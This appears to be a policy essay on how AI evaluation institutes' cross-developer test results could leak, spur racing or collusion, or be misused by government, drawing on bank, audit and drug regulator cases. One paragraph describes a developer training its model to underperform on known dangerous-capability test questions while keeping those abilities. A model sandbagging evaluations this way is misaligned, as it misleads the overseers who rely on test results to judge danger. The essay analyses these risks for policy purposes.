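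The 2017 list was less useful to KPMG because other people in the firm found out about it and told its leaders before anybody could change the papers. The PCAOB learned of the leak that February, and KPMG dismissed the employees involved a month later. By then the leak had lasted about two years. According to Mondaq, Scott Marcello, the head of KPMG's audit practice, had learned in March 2016 that staff had received confidential inspection information.

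KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018, and the SEC barred them from practising before it as accountants. In 2022 the PCAOB fined Marcello $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff. This was its largest fine on an individual in a settled case at the time (PCAOB, 2022).

Pooling had little to do with the main leak. KPMG wanted to know which of its own audits the PCAOB would inspect, and that list would have been just as useful if the PCAOB had inspected no other firm. Pooling did matter with the Spanish bank's file, because a partner used information about one bank to win business from another.

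### Supervisory files that reached Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs advised other banks on how to deal with supervisors, including on stress tests. In 2014 it hired Rohit Bansal from the New York Fed. Bansal then obtained confidential documents from Jason Gross, a friend who still worked there. New York state's financial regulator said the two men met about 20 times and about 35 documents changed hands. One of Bansal's clients at Goldman was a bank he used to supervise.

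The files held confidential supervisory information (CSI), a legally protected category that covers most of what examiners learn about a bank. The Federal Reserve said that Goldman had used the information in presentations to win business from existing and potential clients (Protess, 2016). The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* noted that the firm knew it was forbidden to use or disclose CSI in its advisory work.

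Goldman was the first to discover the leak, when its investigators found New York Fed documents on the desk of Joseph Jiampietro, an executive who helped oversee Bansal. The firm fired both men and said it had notified the Fed immediately after discovering what Bansal had done. The Federal Reserve alleged that Jiampietro had been using such material since 2012, two years before Bansal arrived. According to JD Supra, the Fed also alleged that he had hired Bansal specifically to learn how it judged banks' stress tests and risk management.

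Jiampietro denied this, and his lawyer told Fortune (2016) that he had never asked for confidential supervisory information or used it for anybody's benefit. The dispute lasted for years and ended in a consent order that permanently barred him from taking part in the affairs of any federally insured bank (RegReport, *Fed bars former Goldman Sachs employee over disclosure of confidential supervisory information*, 2022).

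Goldman paid the Federal Reserve $36 million, according to American Banker. New York state made it pay another $50 million and admit that it had failed to supervise Bansal, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Coughs Up $50M Over Doc Leak*. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft, and the Federal Reserve (2015) barred Bansal from banking for life.

This leak was possible because the New York Fed held files on many banks. Goldman already had its own supervisory letters and could not have used them to win advisory clients. The leaked documents were valuable because they covered other banks and showed how the Fed judged them.

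### Seven banks in the press

In the summer of 2023, Bloomberg News reported that the Federal Reserve had taken confidential action against seven banks after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. American Banker's *Leaks reignite debate over banks' confidential supervisory information* lists them as Citizens Financial Group, Fifth Third, M&T, KeyCorp, Huntington, Regions and First Citizens. Bloomberg also described an "onslaught" of similar actions against banks with more than $100 billion in assets.

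The news story itself revealed the leak, but finding the source was much harder. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee wrote to the Federal Reserve, arguing that someone inside it had leaked the information to show that supervisors were being tougher. Others suspected that the banks or their representatives had leaked it to expose the Fed to criticism. Todd Phillips, a law professor and former lawyer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, thought the banks were talking to the press when they should have been using the official appeals process. A banker who leaked would have risked a ban from the industry and criminal prosecution. American Banker did not report that anyone had been identified or punished.

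Whether pooling contributed to the leak depends on who talked. One Federal Reserve employee could have supplied all seven names, or a reporter could have collected them one at a time from people at the banks. In the second case, the supervisor's combined knowledge would have played no part, and splitting up a regulator's files would not prevent that kind of leak.

### Which routes fit an AI evaluator

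All four routes are open at an institute that tests several AI developers, though the risks differ from those at a bank regulator.

Hackers who broke into AISI or CAISI would probably find less to steal than the OCC's hackers did, but what they found would be easier to use. They would not ordinarily get the models, which stay with the developers. They might get a table of results that already ranks every leading company, whereas the OCC's hackers had 150,000 emails to sort through. They might also get working methods of defeating safeguards that the developers had not yet fixed. Criminals could use these methods directly, which makes them more dangerous to the public than most bank secrets.

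The hackers who breached the OCC needed only one badly protected account, so each additional agency with access also adds risk. If members of CAISI's taskforce circulate results by email, a breach at any one of them could expose the results, however well CAISI protects its own systems.

An AI evaluator would also find it harder to recover from a breach, because developers, unlike banks, can withdraw their cooperation.

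Cases of trading for profit are a weaker guide to AI evaluation. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta have listed shares, but each has many other businesses, and one test result is unlikely to move the share price as much as a drug decision moves a small company's. A result that delayed a flagship model might be an exception. Evaluators also see fewer firms. Assuming, as before, a 5% chance per company per quarter, someone who sees five companies' figures has a 23% chance of finding a tradable surprise each quarter, compared with 60% for Thompson, who saw 18 companies' figures.

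Someone could also profit by selling the information. A developer's private investors, or prospective ones, might pay for an accurate comparison of its next model with its rivals'. Traders in the shares of chip makers and other suppliers whose sales depend on which lab is ahead might also pay for it. Regulators who watch the stock market for suspicious trades might not notice a private sale.

Knowledge is most likely to leak through staff who change jobs, because developers want evaluators' skills much as KPMG wanted people who understood inspections. Sweet had to download files, but an AI researcher could remember which of five companies had the weakest safeguards and which kind of attack worked on all of them. Some of that knowledge is ordinary professional experience that nobody can unlearn, so it is hard to say what counts as a leak. Staff who leave a lab for an institute and later return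 would bring back knowledge of the lab's competitors.

The KPMG case is the closest parallel to a leak of the test itself, because the questions and tasks that evaluators keep secret are like the PCAOB's inspection plans. A developer that learned them could train its model on them, and the model's scores would rise more than its abilities or safeguards had improved. The developer could also train the model to do badly on the known questions about dangerous skills while leaving those skills intact. The public might then get a more dangerous model than the evaluator had recorded.

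Either an institute's staff or the developers could leak results to the press. Some staff may believe that the public has a right to know which product has weak safeguards. Each developer learns its own results, and one that did well could tell a journalist to make rivals that stayed silent look worse. Phillips made the same point about banks, arguing that if some advertise a clean bill of health, the others seem not to have one. With so few leading companies, two or three such disclosures could reveal a good deal about the rest.

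Whoever receives leaked information might be the first to discover the leak. Microsoft discovered the OCC breach, while KPMG and Goldman each discovered what their own employees had done. Goldman reported its discovery to a supervisor with power over its whole business. An AI developer that found an employee with a rival's test results would have less to fear from an institute that can only advise, so it might be slower to report the leak.

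It is unclear whether any leak of cross-developer results from AISI or CAISI is on record. The six cases concern banks, medicines and audits, so they cannot confirm or rule out such a leak. Former CAISI officials have spoken to the Associated Press about the institute's dealings with the White House, but that is different from disclosing companies' results.

The absence of a known leak would be weak evidence that none has happened. Liang's scheme lasted nearly five years, and AISI began testing models in November 2023. If an employee had started selling its results that month, the scheme would have to continue until the summer of 2028 to last as long as Liang's.

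## What rivals might do if they knew the ranking

A developer that learned its rank, from a leak or by working backwards from published figures, might do harm by cutting corners on safety to overtake a rival or stay ahead of one, or by reaching an understanding with its rivals to compete less. Racing speeds up development and collusion slows it down, so evidence that developers would do one isn't evidence that they would do the other.

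### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument that information makes a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up to win.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety level 0.5 scores 0.7. It beats a team with capability 1.5 that takes every precaution and scores 0.5.

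The model also includes the number of teams, n, and their enmity, e. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners, because precautions can change a score by at most 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors then compare three information settings. In each they look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain if it alone changed its safety level.

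With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds danger in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added danger balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

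With private information, each team knows only its own capability. It chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so less capable teams take more risks.

With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the outcome depends on Δ, the best team's lead over the second-best. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The runner-up can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it holds back, it gets (1 − e)s on average from the leader's AI. Overtaking is better for the runner-up only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is large enough.

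The table gives the chance of disaster when there are two labs, e = 1, μ = 2, and lab A has a capability of 1.5.

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab B's capability is 1.3 | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| Lab B's capability is 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible capabilities | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Once both labs know the gap, A chooses a safety level of only 0.2 if B is close behind, but takes every precaution if B is too far behind to be a threat. On average over all the possible pairs, the close races add more danger than the one-sided races remove.

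AI developers are closest to the private setting, since each knows its own unreleased model much better than its rivals'. If an evaluator gave them all the scores, they would be in the public setting. They would learn less from a bare ranking, because A's safety level depends on the size of its lead, which a ranking doesn't show.

The result also depends on the number of labs and the values of e and μ. With two labs and both e and μ at 0.5, the average risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information, so disclosure makes the race safer. With five labs, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is about 67% either way, because a five-lab race is already so dangerous that information hardly matters. If μ rises to 5, disclosure more than doubles the risk, from 17% to 39%. Nobody has measured e or μ for real AI developers, so the model shows how disclosure could cause harm but not how likely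 that is.

### When learning the gap lowers the risk

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states racing for a dangerous military technology, with luck affecting who wins. Their parameter m, "decisiveness", sets how much a lead matters. The odds in the leader's favour are exp(m × lead) to 1. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52% of the time at m = 1 and about 65% at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

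In the main simulation, public information was safer than private information when m, which measures how decisive a small lead is, was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When m is low, a state gains little by cutting corners against a close rival, and it still benefits from learning that a distant rival is no threat. Having no information was never more dangerous than having private information.

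Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 long-range missiles to its own 40. The authors argue that accurate information about Soviet forces might have prevented the race. They also cite Albert Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

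The United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it built most of them after learning that the Soviet Union was not ahead. This weakens the missile example, because correcting a mistake may not stop a race that has already started.

Disclosure can also start a race. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, when the two countries were close in capability, and the United States rushed to launch its own, reaching orbit four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret, and the authors credit that secrecy with avoiding a race.

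A large gap can lead the side that is behind to take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) examines when states use a technology before learning to make it safe. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A state that is far behind may gamble on an unsafe technology because it has no other way to catch up.

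Disclosure is therefore most likely to reduce risk when the two sides are not bitter enemies, a small lead does not settle the outcome, and the ranking shows that a feared rival is well behind. AISI's finding that leading open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones could reassure an American company worried about Chinese competitors. A ranking of the American companies would probably show them close together, since Anthropic and OpenAI made the same jump in cyber skills at about the same time.

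The racing argument depends most on the premise that a small lead wins a very large prize. So far that fits the AI market poorly, because several companies sell competing models and one that falls a few months behind can catch up with its next release. The premise would become more plausible if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because a small lead could then grow. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this process has already begun to shorten the time between generations of models.

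### Competition law and the intermediary

Collusion is the opposite worry. If lab A learned that its unreleased model was 8 points ahead of the next best, it might postpone an expensive training run because no customer had a better alternative. If every lab knew the others' positions, they could all slow down together, and customers would get worse products than they would under competition. The Federal Reserve had a related fear, that competitors would misuse the information, when it refused to let banks share their review findings.

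In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself, but they judge an exchange of information by its effects, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978). They consider how few firms are in the market and what kind of information the firms exchanged. Current or future figures are more suspect than old ones, and secret figures for named firms are more suspect than public averages.

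Passing the information through a third party does not make the exchange lawful. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let a case proceed against oil companies that had compared salaries with the help of a consultant. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also cover exchanges through a third party.

A 1996 American policy for health care described a safe way to run such an exchange. The authorities would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, no provider accounted for more than 25% of it, and readers could not identify any provider. They withdrew the policy in 2023, but it is still a useful comparison. An average of five labs' scores on models released a year ago would have met most of the conditions, though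 each lab could still subtract its own score to find the average of the other four. A table of named scores for unreleased models would have met only the condition that a third party run the survey.

It is less certain whether capability scores count as sensitive, because most of the case law concerns prices, wages and output. Scores for released models probably matter little, since any company can test a rival's public product. But a score for an unreleased model is secret, current and specific to one company, and it describes the quality of a product that will soon compete with the others. The market also has very few firms. Those features would worry a court even if the test measured hacking, because skill at hacking also helps a model write software.

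Competition authorities have punished collusion on quality before. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites the European case against carmakers that agreed not to do better than emissions law required. The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million in 2021, because they had agreed to this although they had the technology to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly. Like cleaner exhaust, AI safeguards cost money and mostly protect people other than the customer. If companies learned that their safeguards were all equally weak, they could agree to leave them that way. This would be worse for safety than an agreement to build less capable models.

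A government intermediary changes the legal position because the Sherman Act requires an agreement. If CAISI sent every developer a ranking on its own initiative, the developers would not have agreed to exchange anything. If they had arranged with one another to submit results in return for a comparison, a plaintiff could call that an agreement. Encouragement from officials would not be enough to protect them, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' tacit approval gives price-fixers no immunity.

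*The “Safety” Cartel*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when the commentary was written. It also claims, without giving a source, that the labs' test results from the American institute are shared across the group. If that were true, the collusion argument would be much stronger.

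Developers already face a lawsuit over coordination, though it concerns a slowdown rather than test results. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that subscribers sued the four companies in September 2026, after their leaders publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to an agreement to do so. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies could begin without one.

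Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Some antitrust experts replied that existing law already allows cooperation to prevent a catastrophe, and cited an earlier official statement permitting companies to share cybersecurity information. Holland & Knight, however, considers existing protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, only partial.

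The collusion argument depends on developers receiving identifiable, up-to-date scores and agreeing to act on them. An evaluator that keeps the comparison to itself does not create that risk. If developers did receive the scores, each could also compete less hard without any agreement, which American law generally allows, and customers would still be worse off.

### The case for letting developers know

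Developers can already compare released models through public benchmarks and their own tests, so a ranking of those models would add little and could do little harm. Developers would learn much more from a ranking of unreleased models.

Knowing the ranking could help rivals slow down together. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. A company that pauses needs to know that its rivals have also paused, and public benchmarks cannot show this for models the companies have not released.

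*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem for two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a rate β with its rival's.

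Whether the firms can sustain a joint slowdown depends on the size of the risk of disaster. For example, if the risk is constant and α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they cannot sustain one when the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 per unit of time. They can when it is above (1 − g)α, which is 1. Between these two thresholds, both racing and slowing down are stable, and each firm slows only if it expects the other to.

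Secrecy matters in this middle range. If a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag, the rival can use that time to build a lead. A slowdown therefore lasts only if the lag is short. With a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.09 units of time at a risk of 0.6, and about 0.61 at a risk of 0.9. The units are arbitrary, but firms can tolerate roughly seven times as much delay at the higher risk. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag. A government institute that tested unreleased models early and often might do the same.

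This kind of disclosure makes Armstrong's race more dangerous. The models give different results because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond. The threat of a race therefore discourages either firm from starting one. Real developers make new decisions every few months, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but there are more than two of them, and they do not know how large the risk is.

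Other models give reasons for caution. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, suppose that each firm can stop only once and neither is sure its rival is rational. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is fast enough. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe is if being first brings a big enough advantage. In that case, learning that everyone faces the same danger would not slow anybody down.

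Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) explores a different bargain, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. When the reward for leading is high, this works only if the gap between them is of certain sizes, so they would need a trustworthy measurement of it before making the deal.

The argument for sharing the ranking depends on developers believing that the danger is serious and would harm them too. A developer that thinks the risk is small, or that others will bear most of it, has little reason to slow down after learning that a rival is close. It might instead use the ranking to work out how much faster it needs to go.

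## How the government that holds the picture could misuse it

In the leaks at the bank, drug and audit regulators, somebody took or used information without permission. A government can also do harm with test results that its officials are authorized to see. They might use a ranking of AI developers to favour a company they like or punish one they dislike, or withhold results that would embarrass a company. Passwords and staff vetting offer little protection against this, because these officials already have permission to see the results.

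The argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. The government learns how competing developers compare.
2. It takes decisions that help or hurt those developers.
3. The developers and the public cannot inspect the evidence behind the decisions.
4. Favouritism or punishment could therefore go unnoticed.

The United States provided a good test of this argument in 2026, when the Trump administration set up a largely secret system for reviewing models before release while it was in an open dispute with Anthropic.

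### What the government learns

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about defending computer systems against AI-assisted hacking, but Section 3 deals with testing new models.

That section gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, makes the decision. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who leads cyber policy at the White House, but does not need their agreement.

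The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and early access lets them, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

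The order requires government access to come with "appropriate" protections covering confidentiality, cyber-security, insider risk and intellectual property, along with limits on use and disclosure. Most of these guard against leaks. Limits on use could prevent misuse, but the order leaves the details to the framework, which the government has not published. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that suspected officials of misusing its results would have to rely on something else, such as a contract or trade secrets law.

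If two competitors take part, the NSA can compare them on the same tests. Its picture would be narrower than AISI's because the benchmark covers only cyber skills, but the NSA wants every company included. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how complete the NSA's picture is. CAISI, which has agreements with five developers, also has its own picture.

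The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No expert outside the government is in a position to catch a mistake or a biased decision.

### Decisions that help or hurt developers

Designating a model as covered can delay it by up to 30 days. That is a long time in a market where developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, as Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing the government over the framework's secrecy, so its filings make one side's case.

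The choice of trusted partners determines which customers a developer can serve first and which of their competitors have to wait. The framework's scope also affects competition. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column, cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the review would cover only top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones. Companies selling those cheaper models would then face no delay.

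The government has also acted outside the framework against a single developer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology abroad. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably screen its users by nationality. Protect Democracy alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply, and that the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model.

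Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had gone 18 days without general sales of its best products while preparing to list on the stock market. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* put its recent valuation at $965 billion.

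The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which could limit federal agencies' use of its models. Anthropic had insisted on safeguards to prevent the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The NSA director, who decides which models are covered, therefore works for a department that had recently penalised one of the developers.

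These decisions are public and have large effects on companies, but nobody outside the government can establish whether comparative test results influenced any of them.

### What outsiders can inspect

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official added that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 7 August Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records subject to exemptions, to ask four agencies for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It did not ask for the classified benchmark.

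The group sued on 1 September. Its lawyers argued in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that Trump's order provided for classifying only the benchmark, not the framework. In mid-September, Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government had responded with 132 pages of records, which he thought revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request.

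On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four agencies that it was withholding the remaining 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

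| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, cyber-security information law, internal advice |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | National security, cyber-security information law, confidential business information |

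The national security exemption applies to classified records, but the official said in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified all or part of it afterwards. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions apply.

The government offered the draft order as its only record on the framework's legal authority. If no other document explains that authority, a company that wanted to challenge a decision would struggle to know which power to contest.

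The messages about trusted partners are the best evidence of how the system works. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers put forward their own customers, which would limit officials' freedom to choose favourites. But a White House office also apparently holds the customer lists of competing AI companies, which are themselves valuable comparative information.

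Hickok (2026) observes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO, Congress's auditor, no role. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually review.

### Control over CAISI

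CAISI was the part of the American government that told the public something about how models compare. In the week after Trump signed the order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models internally.

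Other evidence partly confirms the account. In November the Associated Press reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun to ask why. But the halt was not complete, since CAISI and AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* also mentions published assessments of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

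One innocent explanation for this pattern is that Lutnick had made assessing adversaries' AI one of CAISI's tasks. If the pattern continued, it would still distort public knowledge, because people would learn that American models beat Chinese ones without learning which American models had the weakest safeguards.

Even a complete halt would help some companies more than others, because those with weak safeguards would avoid public blame.

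The Commerce Department also took down its earlier page about the new testing agreements a week after announcing them, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) confirmed in May. Reuters could not establish why. Unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times reprint said that the White House had ordered the removal while it completed the executive order.

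CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and was out after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His departure is well documented, but the explanations for it come from unnamed sources. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House demanded his resignation after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials told the Journal they blamed his departure on the administration's feud with the company.

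A government could reasonably worry about a director who had recently worked for a company he would be testing. However, the White House could have dealt with that worry before appointing him, and he was dismissed only weeks after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic. Without a published conflict-of-interest rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House would have treated a former OpenAI or Google employee the same way.

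His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily. Politico had reported that Fall took part in talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access to their models. If so, the head of the testing body was also helping settle a dispute between the government and a company whose models his staff tested.

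CAISI has since moved closer to the White House. The Associated Press reported that officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current employees. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise decisions or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. If the account is right, the informality is itself a problem, because a request for one company's results may leave no record.

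None of this proves that anyone wanted to help or hurt a particular developer. The Journal's sources described a struggle between offices, in which Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing and other officials resented a new group for doing work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. The struggle alone could explain why CAISI stopped publishing and why the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities it launched in July.

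### How unequal treatment could go unnoticed

The four labs from the earlier example scored 72, 64, 61 and 47 on a test of hacking ability. Suppose the government has to choose the score at which a model becomes covered and faces a delay.

| Threshold | Covered labs |
|---|---|
| 70 | A |
| 63 | A, B |
| 60 | A, B, C |

An official who wanted to delay B's model but not C's could set the threshold at 63, but without seeing the scores would have to guess where to set it. Trump's order does not require the agencies to fix the threshold before they see any results, and because they have to "maintain" the process, they can presumably revise it later.

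An official could also favour a company without changing the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the test has 100 questions, so each score has a standard error of about five points. If C's model would average 61 over many runs, it has about a 40% chance of scoring below 60 on one run and avoiding the delay. If the official lets C take the test twice and counts the lower score, that chance rises to 64%. Retesting a borderline model is sensible, so the decision would look reasonable by itself. It would be favouritism only if B would not have got the same second chance.

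B would see only its own score of 64 and its designation, both correct. To discover the unequal treatment, it would have to learn how the government handled C, and C has no reason to tell it. Only an official with every lab's results could notice the difference, and that might be the same official who caused it. The order requires the NSA director to consult several other people, who might object, but they all work for the same president.

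A misused comparison would be much harder to detect than a false result. If the government claimed that a harmless model was dangerous, the developer could run its own tests and complain.

### Replies to the argument

Taking part is voluntary, and Section 3 states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A developer that distrusts the NSA can refuse to hand over its models. This gives officials a practical reason to be fair, because if developers caught the government favouring some of them, it would soon have fewer models to test.

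But the disclaimer limits only what the government can do under Section 3, and the action against Anthropic relied on export-control law. A developer thinking of refusing now knows that the government can use other powers to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic case affects industry's compliance with the voluntary policy. Companies have also complied with informal requests. According to Protect Democracy, which cites CNBC, OpenAI agreed in June to limit new models to partners the government had vetted. It may have done so because it shared the government's concerns, or because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

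Each developer also knows something about its own results. Trump's order provides for sharing assessments with developers "as appropriate", and Anthropic was able to dispute the June directive publicly as soon as it arrived. This knowledge protects a developer from crude abuse but, as B's position shows, the developer still cannot tell whether a rival got better treatment. Hickok suspects that developers without a security clearance may not even learn how their own models scored.

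Secrecy also has legitimate purposes. Hickok accepts that publishing the benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also protects developers' trade secrets, such as unreleased scores and customer lists. The Semafor column argues that the review is mainly a way to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation must remain secret.

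These are good reasons to withhold test questions, scores and perhaps the names of partners, but much weaker reasons to withhold the rules. A hostile hacker would learn little from the criteria for choosing trusted partners or from the legal basis of the framework. Those documents would let outsiders judge whether the government was treating companies equally, and they are mostly what Protect Democracy requested.

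OpenAI has asked the government to do more testing. In June it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for this if it expected the government to use its results against it. However, it was supporting a civilian institute that it had worked with since 2024, at a time when control was moving towards the NSA and the White House. It also had less reason to worry than Anthropic, which was in a public feud with the administration.

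The White House can also point to the voluntary accord that Trump and several AI companies signed in September. It provides for an independent committee and for outside auditors, whom the companies promised to hire by the end of the year. The companies want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). But these bodies will check the companies, not how officials use what they learn about them. The Super Intelligence Force now oversees the government's own work on AI. It is led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose usual work is also secret.

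### Whether it has happened

Neither the court filings nor the press reports from 2026 document a case in which American officials used comparative test results against a developer.

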